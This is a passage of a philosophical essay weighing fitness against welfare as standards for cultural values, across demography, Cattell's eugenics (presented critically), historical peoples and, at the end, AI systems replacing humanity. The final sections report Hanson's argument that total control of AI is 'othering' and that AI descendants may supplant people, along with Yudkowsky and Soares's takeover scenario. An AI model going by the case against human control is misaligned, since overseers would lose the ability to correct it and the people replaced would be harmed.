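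Parents pay most of the cost of raising children, while taxes fund much of the cost of pensions and care, so the shift strains governments more than these totals suggest. In Japan, people over 65 already make up 29 per cent of the population and children under 15 only 11 per cent, according to Population Reference Bureau figures reported in Baq.kz's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* Later retirement and immigration can help, though immigration can't help every country at once.

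Some people welcome a smaller population because it would do less damage to nature. Spears and Geruso reply that it would come too late to help with climate change, since the world has to cut emissions over the next few decades. Wood Mackenzie gives some support for this, estimating that the population would grow by around 700 million by 2060 even in a pessimistic scenario for births. The reply works less well for forests and wild animals, which would probably have more room in 2200 if there were fewer people.

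### How to count people who are never born

Spears and Geruso also argue that it is good when more people get to live good lives. This would be a reason to regret depopulation even if everyone who remained were just as well off. Three views in population ethics differ considerably on whether it is a good reason.

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare overall, so an extra happy life makes the world better. On the average view, it is the one with the most welfare per person. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist don't lose anything. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people".

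Suppose a village has a hundred people with a lifetime welfare of 7 each. If they have large families, the next generation will also have a hundred people with a welfare of 7. If they have small families, it will have seventy people with a welfare of 8, because each child gets more attention and land is cheaper. Couples who plan smaller families have children at different times, so the seventy would be different people from the hundred who would have been born into large families.

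| View | Larger families | Smaller families | Verdict on smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,400 | 1,260 | Worse |
| Average | 7 | About 7.4 | Better |
| Person-affecting | 7 for each person now alive | 7 for each person now alive | Neither better nor worse |

The verdicts also depend on different facts. On the person-affecting view, smaller families are worse if a shortage of carers lowers the welfare of the people now alive to 6.5, but better if having the number of children they want raises it to 7.5. Neither change reverses the other two verdicts. The average view's verdict would reverse if *After the Spike* is right that a smaller world is a poorer one. For example, if each of the seventy children has a welfare of 6.5 and their parents have 7, the average falls to about 6.8.

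All three views have consequences that many people can't accept. The total view implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In 2021 Spears and more than two dozen other philosophers and economists argued that implying this conclusion isn't a sufficient reason to reject a theory. The average view implies that if everyone alive is in agony, adding someone in slightly less agony makes things better. On a person-affecting view, if everyone chose to have no children and lived out their lives contentedly, the end of humanity would be no loss.

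There is no settled way to choose among the three views. Someone who thinks depopulation is a tragedy probably accepts something like the total view, at least for lives that are clearly good. But none of the three depends on whether a norm spreads well or which culture the missing children would have belonged to.

### What people gained as births fell

The values that lowered births also changed the lives of the people who held them. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many American states gave young unmarried women legal access to the contraceptive pill. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that this access helped more of them marry later and train as lawyers and doctors. A woman who can plan when to have a child can start long training without expecting to abandon it.

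Education also benefits a woman however many children she has. It makes it easier for her to read a contract, earn her own living and leave a violent husband. If births were all that mattered, her schooling would count as a loss if it led her to have two children instead of five. It would count as mostly a gain under any of the standards in the last section that concern people's lives.

Romania shows what can happen when a government treats births as the goal. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned most abortions and made contraceptives very hard to get. Fertility rose from about 1.9 children per woman to about 3.7 in a year. It then fell again as women found illegal ways to end pregnancies, and thousands died from unsafe abortions before the policy ended in 1989. Many parents left children they couldn't support in state orphanages, where conditions were often terrible. The rise in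 births during the first year didn't make the policy a moral success, so higher births alone aren't enough to make a norm better.

Spears and Geruso reject coercion, and the total view doesn't require it. Someone can believe that another happy child would make the world better without thinking that any particular woman must have one. Similarly, it would be good if more people gave a kidney to a stranger, but a hospital may not take one by force.

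They also argue that a stable population is compatible with equality between women and men. Sweden is some evidence for this, since it had about two children per woman in 2010, when most Swedish mothers had paid jobs. By 2024 the figure had fallen to about 1.4, so the combination is evidently hard to sustain.

### Small families by choice and by hardship

Suppose two couples each have one child. One couple wanted one and is happy. The other wanted three but couldn't afford a larger flat until it was too late to have more. Both couples have the same effect on the birth rate and, other things equal, the same fitness. But the second couple doesn't have the family they wanted, and a government could help couples like them without asking anyone to change their values.

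Many people are in something like the second position. In the Population Fund's 2025 survey of adults in fourteen countries, 39 per cent said that money had limited or would limit how many children they had. Pravda.Ru's *India's population to hit 1.7 billion before peaking in 40 years* cites figures from the Fund's 2026 report, in which Indian women aged 18 to 39 gave 2.1 children as the ideal. India's actual fertility rate is 1.9. Among childless people aged 35 to 39, about 85 per cent wanted to become parents.

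Such answers need careful reading, because people may name the number of children they consider proper, or the number they would have in a life with no other plans. The opposite problem is also common, since nearly a third of the adults in the 2025 survey had been through an unintended pregnancy, either their own or a partner's. Better access to contraception would help such people and probably lower births. Helping people have the number of children they want could therefore raise or lower the birth rate. *UN agency* reports that the Population Fund now advises governments not to aim narrowly at either.

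A value can be hard to separate from a hardship, because what some families value can create hardship for others. In South Korea, where fertility is among the lowest in the world, about four in five schoolchildren have private lessons. Paying for these lessons means parents can afford fewer children, but stopping would put their own child behind the others. Each family might prefer that families in general bought less tutoring and had more children, but no family can bring that about alone.

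This is the kind of shared pattern that worries Hanson, and he is right that individual choice won't easily correct it. But it is bad because parents have fewer children than they wanted and children lose their evenings. It would be just as bad in a country where immigration kept the population growing. If a couple faced no such pressure and still wanted only one child, the low fitness of that choice would give them no reason to think they had chosen badly.

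### What fitness adds

Judging by fitness and judging by welfare can lead to opposite conclusions about the same fall in births. Suppose that modern secular people keep having too few children to replace themselves, but the Amish and the Haredim have enough extra children to keep world population at eight billion. The secular culture does very badly in competition, but if the lives are equally good, the world has as many good lives as before, and as many possible inventors.

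Suppose instead that every culture shrinks by a quarter in each generation. None loses ground to another, so none has low relative fitness. Yet this case should worry Jones, as well as Spears and Geruso, because eight billion people become fewer than two billion within six generations. The welfare case depends on how many people there are and how well they live, while relative fitness measures only each culture's share of the population.

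A supporter of the fitness standard could instead look at absolute numbers and say that a norm is worse if it makes humanity shrink. This standard is much closer to the total view and will often agree with it, but only when the extra lives are good, a condition the total view already includes. If the extra lives would be miserable, as in the worst Romanian orphanages, the population grows but total welfare may fall.

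The welfare case still depends on facts that the study of selection can supply. Someone who holds the total view and fears depopulation should want to know whether low fertility will correct itself as fertile groups multiply. Hanson forecasts that it will, which would make the decline temporary. Arenberg and colleagues warn that even the fertile groups may dwindle, in which case the total loss of good lives would be much larger.

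## Values that help a group defeat its rivals

A culture can replace its neighbours over centuries by having more children, or in a few years by winning a war. Judged by relative fitness, the two successes are alike, because a group's share of the population rises whether it gains members or its rivals lose them. Anyone who judges values by fitness therefore has to address values that succeed by defeating other people. The psychologist Raymond Cattell discussed this more than almost anyone.

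### Cattell's grand experiment

Cattell (1905–1998) became one of the most cited psychologists of the twentieth century, mainly for his work on measuring personality and intelligence. In *A New Morality from Science* (1972), he set out Beyondism, a religion without revelation in which the survival of groups is the final test of morals. Two of his chapter summaries, *The Basic Logic of Beyondism* and *The Moral Directives from the Beyondist Goal*, which a sympathetic blog reposted in 2022, explain how the test was meant to work:

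1. Science finds that evolution is the main process in the universe, so human evolution should be our first goal.
2. Selection among groups has the last word, because even the most capable individuals need a group that lasts.
3. Nations should therefore develop in different directions, in both customs and genes, and compete.
4. Researchers should record what each nation tries and how it fares.
5. The nations that survive show which values were better, and everyone has to accept that many nations will fail.

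Cattell called this "cooperative competition", and he expected it to favour kindness within a group. Groups whose members help each other tend to outlast groups whose members don't, so he regarded the Ten Commandments and similar codes as products of selection among groups. He thought charity to a fellow citizen was a duty, but that an outright gift from one nation to another was wrong because it hides which of them has the better habits.

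Nations fail slowly, so Cattell also proposed some earlier signs of success. In his view, a custom is suspect if it was common in societies that failed, and more likely to be sound if it has lasted a long time. He considered a society more advanced if it could cope with a wide range of conditions and if it produced highly intelligent people and made use of them.

Cattell told those who doubted that evolution was the right goal that only better minds could settle the doubt, and that people could get better minds only by evolving. This "forced choice" argument is a reason to want better thinking, but selection among groups may not provide it. Cattell admitted that oysters and opossums have survived for a very long time without changing, so he added the ability to cope with a wide range of conditions as a second criterion. Schools and open argument can also improve people's thinking within a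 few years, whereas a contest between nations may take centuries.

The contest is also a poor test of morals, because a group can win by being larger. Suppose an honest nation has one million people and a corrupt one has three million, and honesty makes each person 50% more effective in war. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, the honest nation's chance is 1.5/4.5, or one in three. Cattell recognised the problem. He wrote that war had tended to wipe out small countries however efficient they were, and he wanted to keep groups closer in size and prevent any of them from gaining a monopoly of power.

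These rules would make the experiment fairer, but a nation might break them. If ten nations agreed to the rules and one secretly armed itself and conquered the other nine, its values would have passed the survival test. Cattell would presumably object that it had ruined the experiment. That objection is reasonable, but it judges the nation by a standard other than survival.

### Phasing out a people

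Cattell invented the word "genthanasia" for ending a declining people through education and birth control, "without a single member dying before his time". He thought others should be extremely scrupulous before letting any human group die out, but doubted that more vital groups would keep leaving it much room. He also thought imperial expansion had probably been the quickest way to replace inadequate groups, and hoped that human varieties would diverge into separate species.

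In *The Racist Past of the American Psychology Establishment*, Tucker traces these ideas to the 1930s. In 1933 Cattell suggested that leading nations might reduce the numbers of "backward" peoples by birth control, segregation or sterilisation. In 1938 he named Black people as a race that should come to an end through restricted births and life in reserves and asylums. He also believed for most of his life that children of racially mixed parents inherit badly matched impulses, which Tucker calls scientific nonsense.

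Tucker, a psychologist, was one of three academics who raised these views with the American Psychological Association in 1997, when its charitable foundation was about to give Cattell a lifetime award. The foundation postponed the ceremony two days before it was due, and Cattell withdrew before a panel could report. In an open letter, he wrote that he believed in equal opportunity and that his critics had taken his words out of context. According to Milite's *Cattell, Raymond Bernard*, Cattell also said he had only ever advocated voluntary eugenics.

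That defence is hard to reconcile with the 1933 proposal that some nations reduce the numbers of others. Genthanasia has the same difficulty, because a whole people can die out voluntarily only if everyone in it agrees to have no children. Otherwise, somebody has to overrule those who want them.

A defender of the survival test could reject all of Cattell's beliefs about race, and with them much of his programme, but the test would still imply that a people's decline shows its values to be worse and that other nations shouldn't rescue it. Suppose two countries have the same customs and the rains fail in one of them. If its neighbours withhold food, many people starve, and the difference between the two countries reflects only rainfall. Even on Cattell's terms, sending food would make the comparison fairer, because the country's values didn't cause the drought. Most people also think the starving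 have a claim to help, whether or not it spoils a comparison.

### Hanson's predecessors

Hanson discussed Cattell in a post of 26 October 2026, *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (the full title also includes Cattell's name). He had asked a language model which authors had already argued for deliberately steering cultural evolution. Its answer was the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, Cattell (for a later book on Beyondism), the Australian writer John Stewart and the biologist David Sloan Wilson.

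Hanson agrees with all four that people might do better by managing cultural evolution than by leaving it blind, but he complains that none explains how to stop leaders from pretending to manage it while serving themselves and their allies. He considers Skinner's book the best and Cattell's the worst written. He mentions that Cattell wanted direct genetic eugenics, but neither defends this nor objects to it in his summary of the book.

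The four also disagree about what to steer towards. Skinner warned that a culture that puts freedom or dignity ahead of its survival may lose its place in the future to another culture. Wilson wants a world government that would maximise global welfare, and Hanson complains that he doesn't explain how this fits with maximising adaptation. The complaint is fair because the two goals conflict whenever a group can gain by harming outsiders.

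### Four peoples

Both good and bad practices have helped groups last, and both kinds have ruined groups. "Good" and "bad" here refer to how a practice affected people's welfare and rights, including those of outsiders.

In Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, fitness and goodness mostly coincide. In 1483 its residents signed an agreement about their shared pastures and forests, and in 1517 they ruled that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Without this rule, a greedy farmer could have kept adding cows, leaving less grass for everyone else's, until the grass ran out. The villagers were still enforcing the rule in the twentieth century.

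The kingdom of Dahomey, in what is now Benin, long prospered by capturing and selling people. It conquered the port of Ouidah in 1727, and its kings exchanged prisoners of war for European guns and other goods. More than a million captives left through Ouidah, though not all of them under Dahomey's rule. The kingdom paid tribute to a stronger neighbour for much of the period, but it survived until the French conquered it in the 1890s. Historians disagree about how much the slave trade strengthened the kingdom, but even if the trade explains its success, the captives did not benefit.

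The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, by around 1500. After a period of feuding, a leader called Nunuku-whenua forbade killing. Men could still settle a quarrel with sticks, but they had to stop at first blood. The Moriori kept this law for perhaps three hundred years, and it probably helped them survive, since a feud could have destroyed such a small population. Aktuálně.cz's *Proč lidé opakovaně vedou války?*, a review of a book on war among hunter-gatherers, gives a similar explanation for why some Inuit communities apparently had no wars. They were so small that losing even one hunter could be a disaster, so nobody could have won a war.

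In November and December 1835, about 900 Māori from two mainland tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived by ship with muskets. The Moriori, who numbered more than 1,600, met to decide what to do. According to the historian Michael King, some younger men wanted to fight, but elders insisted that Nunuku's law was a moral duty, not a tactic to abandon when conditions changed. The council agreed to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers attacked before it could make the offer, killed more than two hundred people and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

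Nunuku's law lost its advantage when guns arrived, much as the Arctic kayak did. That doesn't mean the law was a mistake during the centuries when it kept the peace, or that the invaders had better values. They had guns and years of experience in the mainland wars, so the Moriori might have lost even if they had fought. In 1870 a colonial court awarded Ngāti Mutunga about 97 per cent of the land, largely because they had conquered it. Someone who judges groups by their success against rivals would have trouble explaining what was wrong with the court's reasoning.

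In April 1856 a girl of about fifteen named Nongqawuse reported that spirits had told the Xhosa of southern Africa to kill their cattle, destroy their grain and stop planting. The dead would then rise, she said, and healthy new herds would appear. Many people were ready to believe her because they had recently lost a long war to the British and a lung disease from Europe was killing their cattle. The historian Jeff Peires estimates that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved. Tens of thousands more left to look for work in the Cape Colony, and the governor, George Grey, took much of their land for settlers.

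The cattle-killing would have been a catastrophe even if the Xhosa had had no rivals, because its worst effect was starvation. Peires reports that the Xhosa called the believers "soft", meaning willing to give up their own wishes for the common good, and the unbelievers "hard". When the dead didn't rise, believers blamed those who had kept their cattle. So the willingness to sacrifice oneself for the group, which Cattell expected selection to favour, made the disaster worse.

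| Case | What fitness explains | What it leaves unjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Grazing rules in Törbel, from 1517: fit and mostly good | Why the pasture and the village's rules lasted | Whether the rules were fair to people who had no right to graze cows |
| Slave-raiding by Dahomey, 1727 to the mid-1800s: fit for a time and bad | How guns and trade may have helped the kingdom survive | What the kingdom and its European buyers did to the captives |
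| The Moriori law of peace, about 1500 to 1835: good, but unfit after the invasion | Why the law suited isolated islands and failed against armed invaders | Whether peaceful lives were good, and whether the invaders did wrong |
| The Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57: unfit and bad | Why a people that destroys its food loses numbers and land | How much to blame believers who acted in good faith, and Grey, who took advantage of the famine |

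Even a judgment of "unfit" depends on whose fitness is measured and over what period. The Xhosa and the Moriori look very unfit over ten years but much less so over two hundred. The prophecy failed, but the Xhosa recovered, and more than eight million South Africans now speak Xhosa as their first language. About a thousand people identified as Moriori in New Zealand's 2018 census.

### Cooperative groups and their enemies

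Wilson answers the fear that Darwinism glorifies conflict by arguing that selection among groups often favours cooperation. He and the biologist E. O. Wilson summed up the idea in 2007: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups, altruistic groups beat selfish groups." His essay "A good social Darwinism" tries to reclaim a label with a terrible history. Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, notes that critics applied the label after the fact, and mostly to theories that weren't really Darwinian.

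An example shows how both halves can be true. Suppose that everyone has one child, plus a bonus equal to the share of cooperators in their group, and that each cooperator has 0.2 fewer children because cooperating takes effort. Group 1 has 80 cooperators and 20 selfish members, while Group 2 has 20 cooperators and 80 selfish members.

| | Children per cooperator | Children per selfish member | Next generation | Cooperators' share |
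|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 164 | Falls from 80% to 78% |
| Group 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 116 | Falls from 20% to 17% |
| Both groups | | | 280 | Rises from 50% to 53% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the total population, because the more cooperative group grows so much faster. If the groups stayed apart, however, selfish members would eventually take over both. Cooperation lasts only if groups keep competing or find other ways to restrain selfish members. In *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, Wilson (2024) states the general principle that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level and tends to be undermined by selection at lower levels.

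Collins's *Social Darwinism is back* describes how Wilson applies this to economics. Adam Smith's invisible hand is the idea that people who pursue their own interests can benefit everyone without meaning to. Wilson thinks this works only where selection among groups has already shaped people's behaviour for the common good. His main evidence is Elinor Ostrom's research on communities, such as Törbel, that manage pastures, fisheries and water without private ownership or government control.

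Collins objects that Ostrom's communities needed certain conditions, including clear boundaries around the group, and that many economic problems have no such boundaries. He also points out that people have used evolution to support every position on the political spectrum. Cattell, for example, too believed that selection among groups had produced altruism, but he drew very different conclusions from it.

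The boundaries are a moral problem as well as a practical one. Törbel's agreement of 1483 barred outsiders who bought land in the village from using the common pastures. This exclusion was mild and perhaps necessary, but cooperation inside a group can also help its members attack outsiders. The Māori invaders of the Chathams had to cooperate to seize the islands.

Selection among groups can favour a group that gains food, whether it grows the food or steals it. Suppose there are two neighbouring groups of a hundred people, and one raids the other. The raiders gain enough food to support twenty more people, while thirty of their neighbours die. The total population falls from 200 to 190, but the raiders' share rises from 50 to 63 per cent. In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published simulations in which altruism towards one's own group and hostility to outsiders evolved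 together, although neither could easily have evolved alone.

War does not always benefit the group that starts it. Joonghwan Jeon, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in a 2026 column for the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun that successful raiders in small societies kept the loot, captives and status for themselves, while everyone in their group faced the risk of revenge. Peace therefore required someone to restrain every would-be raider. States later had enough control over their members to do this, but that control also let them fight much larger wars.

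Wilson's principle explains why this limit is hard to overcome. If cooperation among individuals needs selection among groups, then cooperation among nations seems to need selection among worlds, and there is only one world. People can still build international institutions deliberately, as Wilson hopes. But the goal would have to come from concern for everyone's welfare, because a world government would have no rivals to outcompete.

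### What Hanson can't guarantee

In *Neo Social Darwinism*, Hanson argues that an evolutionary analysis doesn't obviously recommend war, racism or genocide. An attack risks retaliation and condemnation, the victims might have been more useful as allies, and a culture can gain by staying committed to its principles. In *Cultural Network Structure*, he suggests that rules of just war came mostly from cultural evolution among groups, which would mean selection sometimes favours restraint.

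These are often good reasons for peace, but they apply least when the victims are weakest. Suppose a conquest would bring a gain of 10 and retaliation would bring a loss of 40. The conqueror then gains on average whenever the chance of retaliation is below 25 per cent. The Moriori had sworn not to kill, so that chance was close to zero. They were also so isolated that the invaders had little condemnation to fear. The Moriori were willing to be allies, but the invaders preferred to enslave them.

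Hanson admits he "can't guarantee" that his approach "will never recommend such things". He compares it to decision theory, which also doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. If a reader objects that her moral principles do rule out genocide, Hanson replies that he doubts she will always obey them, and that cultural evolution may long outlast them.

The comparison with decision theory is mostly right, because the survival argument can be applied to whatever ends people already have. Someone whose goals include the safety of other peoples will count their destruction as a heavy loss, but a person who wants only his own people to dominate may conclude from the same analysis that they should conquer others.

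His reply about principles is much weaker. People sometimes break their promises, but this doesn't show that promises aren't binding. Similarly, if cultural evolution eventually produced a society that approved of genocide, we would have reason to fear that society, but no reason to think it was right.

The same question applies to the reforms Hanson proposes. *The End Of Culture* suggests markets that would estimate the future adaptive success of particular small groups. A group's governors would be rewarded when its estimate rose and dismissed when it fell. If traders thought that seizing a neighbour's land would help the group, the estimate would rise and the governors would be rewarded for the seizure. Laws against violence could prevent this, but they would exist to protect the neighbours, whatever the effect on the group's estimate.

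### Defence as a condition

A weaker standard keeps part of what is reasonable in Cattell and Hanson. It requires a good culture to be able to defend itself, but doesn't count a culture as better just because it defends itself better. Similarly, people expect a house to stand up but don't consider a bunker the best house just because it would stand longest.

Hanson applies the survival argument in much this way in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, under the slogan "Survival Is A Package Deal". A feature such as pacifism can survive without being adaptive itself if the rest of the culture is adaptive enough to sustain it.

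Suppose a garrison town gives its people a welfare level of 5 and has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century. A market town has a welfare level of 7 and a 95 per cent chance, and an undefended town has a welfare level of 8 and a 40 per cent chance. If survival is the measure, the garrison town is best. If a town needs only a 90 per cent chance of survival, the market town is best, because its people live better than the garrison's and the undefended town falls below the threshold.

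However, a fixed minimum gives strange results near the cutoff. A town with a welfare of 9 and an 89 per cent chance would fail the test, although many people would accept a little more risk for such a good life. It seems better to treat security as one important good that people can weigh against others. No exact point then makes a culture safe enough, and someone still has to judge how much freedom or comfort extra safety is worth.

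Allies can also provide security. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. When rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, it appealed to the Organization of American States, which helped to end the fighting. Costa Rica has lasted more than seventy years without an army. Its example shows that the strength a culture needs depends on its neighbours as much as on its own values. The Moriori had nobody to ask for help, so they might not have been able to do the same.

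For that reason, the condition can't be part of what makes a way of life good. If it were, the Moriori law would have been good in October 1835 and bad by December, when the only change was the arrival of armed strangers. The condition makes more sense as advice to people responsible for a culture's future. A Moriori council that knew what was coming would have had a strong reason to look for weapons, allies or a place to hide. The elders might still have refused to kill, because they believed obeying Nunuku's law mattered more than survival. Others can think the elders chose wrongly without thinking the invaders had better values.

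The need for defence doesn't justify every means of achieving it either. A king on the West African coast in 1750 might have said truthfully that his people would be captured next unless he bought guns, and that European traders wanted captives in exchange. If a culture's first duty were to survive, this would largely excuse him. The danger gave him a strong reason to build walls, seek allies or pay tribute. But the people he would have sold were in danger too, and they had as much right to be free as the people he was trying to protect.

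## Selection among humans and AI systems

Groups of people have so far competed only with each other, but if people build AI systems that can do every job a person can, human cultures could also lose ground to machines. Selection can act on software as well as on families, because a company will run more copies of the program that earns it more money. Experts disagree about whether AI systems will ever outcompete people in general. The possibility is a hard test for the fitness standard because the winning systems might care about nothing that people care about, and might not feel anything.

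### Replacement under each claim

In two centuries, AI systems could be running everything, with no people left. In one version of this future, the systems enjoy their lives, make music and are fond of each other. In another, they build and multiply just as fast but feel nothing, and they stopped making music long ago because it earned no money.

If AI systems count as competitors, the constitutive claim implies that humanity's replacement is an improvement by definition. It also implies that the two futures are equally good, because the systems in them are equally fit. A defender could restrict the claim to selection among humans, but would then need a reason to exclude AI systems, and selection doesn't provide one. A defender who says that people matter because they can enjoy things and suffer has adopted a standard other than fitness.

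Under the survival argument, the judgment depends on what the AI systems preserve. They might keep Renaissance music going for much longer than any human choir could. That would satisfy the choir's founder if she wanted only the notes performed. But if she wanted people to enjoy singing together, a computer playing to an empty hall would achieve none of that. The yearly value in the earlier model would then be zero, so even a very high chance of survival could not raise the total.

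The evidential claim offers little help to anyone here, because norms for living with capable AI systems have no long record. Old norms about trade and promises were tested among people of roughly equal ability who needed each other. A million copies of a program could follow a new norm at once, but that would be closer to one trial than to a million. Quick trials also don't reveal slow harms. For example, letting software do all the hiring might seem to work very well for ten years, but after fifty, nobody may remember how to judge an applicant.

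### AI systems as descendants

In a podcast interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson says people should regard AI systems as literally their descendants. In Darwinian theory, he says, a descendant is something later that shares features with you because you caused it to. Humans already pass on a great deal by copying behaviour, so machines that learn from human behaviour would add another route. He also thinks evolution has made people wary of rivals who live alongside them, even very similar ones such as cousins, but tolerant of descendants, even very different ones. He therefore thinks people who fear AI are mistakenly treating it as a rival instead of a descendant.

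But AI systems could belong in both categories. Grandchildren mostly take over as their grandparents die, whereas an AI system could compete with the people who built it. A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence*, similarly argues that human generations often differ in values, but the young seldom have both the power and the desire to exterminate the old. The literal definition is also too broad. Someone who writes a computer virus in his own style has caused it to share his features, but nobody thinks he should therefore be indulgent towards it.

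Hanson's September 2026 Overcoming Bias post, *Beware Othering AIs* (also titled *Don't Other AIs*), puts the case in moral terms. "Othering" means treating outsiders as barbarians who can't live by civilised rules. Hanson thinks many people now treat AI this way when they insist that only total control could make it safe. He argues that humans are civilised because of their culture, and that people are giving this culture to AI systems as they give it to children, who need discipline while they are young but can later be free. He recalls that defenders of American slavery wrongly predicted that freed slaves would kill everyone.

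One reader answered that children can't become unimaginably cleverer than their parents. Another said that people can shape what AI systems want, a power they never had over each other, and so could build systems that are glad to serve. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a post about one of Hanson's debates, thought that raising children works only because the growing brain limits what they can learn from their upbringing. The slavery comparison is a fair warning against assuming that strange things are dangerous. But anyone who spoke to a slave had ample evidence of ordinary human motives, and the dispute is about whether AI systems have anything like them.

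Hanson gives two reasons to expect AI systems to inherit a lot from humans, according to *Tales from the Drift Wars*, in which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several of his debates. First, firms have to make AI systems act as if they share human values, or nobody will buy them, and schools also form children by pressing them to act in certain ways. Second, competition doesn't drive everything to a single answer. Cities mostly stay where their founders put them, and a choice between democracy and autocracy might persist among machines in the same way.

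In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue instead that we can predict little from a mind's training about what it will want once its situation changes. Natural selection produced people who like ice cream and use contraception, which nobody would have predicted. They argue that a powerful AI system would likewise end up with strange wants and would kill people while satisfying them.

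Hanson (2025) argues in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that this argument proves too much, because it applies to any descendants whom selection or training has changed, including human ones. He doubts that joy is as rare as the book assumes, that training predicts nothing, and that all human influence has to come at the start. His readers disagreed about whether the results of selection can be predicted. Falk Lieder thought a taste for ice cream was predictable, because a body that detects food by a few features, such as sweetness, will respond to anything that has them. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning wouldn't have predicted poetry, chess or monks.

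Hanson's comparison is a good objection to anyone who fears change only when it comes from machines. The survival argument depends on carriers keeping a value, and human descendants may not keep it either. But that is no reason to think AI systems would keep it, so it doesn't follow that the two risks are equal.

Hanson also writes that he isn't sure why speed measured by the clock should matter. It matters a good deal to people alive now, because they would live through a shift in values and power that took twenty years. If the shift took a thousand years, it would happen to their remote descendants, who would grow up with most of it already in place.

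### AI as a remedy for drift

AI has made Hanson somewhat more hopeful about cultural drift. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (Overcoming Bias) observes that most people don't want markets to control more of human life, but they may let markets control much of AI systems' lives. Competition among AI systems could then be strong enough to end drift. The plan fails if people love AI systems so much that they protect them from markets, or fear them so much that the law ties them to human culture. Hanson hopes for an attitude between the two.

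With AI systems, "adaptive" again describes a different kind of thing. A reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that an AI system adapted to a market earns profits for its owner, which is quite different from a culture spreading or people having children. Another reader compared selection to a river cutting a canyon, whose shape nothing was aiming at. AI systems would also reshape the markets that select among them, so they would have no fixed target to adapt to.

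Even if the plan worked, it would stop drift in the AI systems' culture rather than in human culture. Human norms would be no better tested than before unless people began to copy the AI systems. The plan would therefore reassure someone who wants some civilisation, human or not, to keep adapting, and perhaps someone who thinks the AI systems will carry on what she cares about. It would be much less reassuring to someone who worries that humans are losing the ability to correct their own mistakes.

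The title of Hanson's interview for The Trajectory's series on "worthy successors", *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, states a sensible minimum, since a successor that can't last can't preserve anything. But the series is about which intelligences would deserve to steer the future, and outcompeting others doesn't make an intelligence deserving.

Hanson's own hopes for the future include more than adaptive success. He told Info-Tech that he wants civilisation to get big as long as its members are about as content as most humans have been, or find their lives as meaningful. In Lantz's paraphrase, vast uniformity would disappoint him, however successful it was. Contentment and complexity are therefore separate standards from adaptive fitness, since a future could be adaptive and fail both.

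### Whether successors would have experiences

According to Lantz, the AI researcher Katja Grace challenged Hanson in their debate by imagining a world where all that happens is that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She was fairly sure that it would leave out whatever she cares about. Hanson asked whether the same might already be true of her. A desire for status could explain much of what people do, yet they don't conclude that their lives are worthless. Grace answered that a process that merely raises a number differs from someone who enjoys what she is doing, even if the same model predicts the behaviour of both.

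Hanson replied that experience would be cheap to provide. If customers care whether an AI system has experiences, he argued, they will pay for one that does, and firms will add whatever produces those experiences. He guessed that people would pay at least 5 per cent more for an assistant, driver or cook that could feel. Grace doubted that anyone could add conscious joy so cheaply. She also suspected that some buyers would prefer an assistant without feelings.

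That suspicion seems right for a lot of work. Someone who wants the floors cleaned at three in the morning may prefer a cleaner that can't mind the hour. Buyers also pay for what they can observe, which is the appearance of feeling. Hanson thinks the easiest way to produce the appearance is to produce the feeling, but this is doubtful for systems that learn from human writing. That writing contains many descriptions of joy, and a system could learn to produce similar ones whether or not it feels joy.

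Someone also has to provide the 5 per cent. As long as people buy most of what AI systems make, they can insist on systems that enjoy their existence. If AI-run firms come to sell mainly to other AI-run firms, feeling would last only if it were useful in some other way or required by law.

Hanson says there is little to discuss about consciousness, because nobody will ever see physical proof of it. If he is right, replacing humans with AI systems is a very large gamble. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems have lives as good as ours, and that a hundred billion of them would replace ten billion people. On the total view in population ethics, the gamble looks attractive because it raises the expected number of good lives from ten billion to fifty billion, though it also carries an even chance that no conscious beings are left and nothing good remains. On a person-affecting view,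 the new systems' happiness doesn't make up for the deaths of the people they replace. The systems' adaptive fitness would be the same whether or not their lives were good.

Some who object to replacement would still accept very strange successors. *Why I am not a successionist* considers a simulation that runs the writer's family and all their descendants at enormous speed, then lets the last generation out to repopulate the world. The writer thinks this might be fine, provided that everyone in the simulation lived an equally real life, because he values each life along the way. He objects to skipping those lives, so how much a successor differs from us isn't decisive for him.

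### Loyalty to people or to a lineage

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks it may well destroy everything of value, defended favouring human beings outright. Hanson calls this a "partiality" and asks whether evolution would sustain it. In Lantz's paraphrase, a faction is fertile if its success also spreads its supporters' genes or ideas, as with a family or a region, and infertile if it doesn't. Supporters of "Earth people" against "space people" could win today by forbidding anyone to leave Earth, but they would keep their own descendants out of a much larger territory. Hanson thinks humans who oppose AI descendants are making the same mistake, because creatures loyal to their lineage will outlast those loyal to their present form.

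Mowshowitz accepted that he was partial and thought this was good. He thought someone with no preference about what the universe contains would be worse. He treats being human as a sign of other things he values. He isn't asking for his own customs to last forever, and said he would mostly be content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. When Hanson said that AI systems could inherit our ideas if not our genes, Mowshowitz replied that nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

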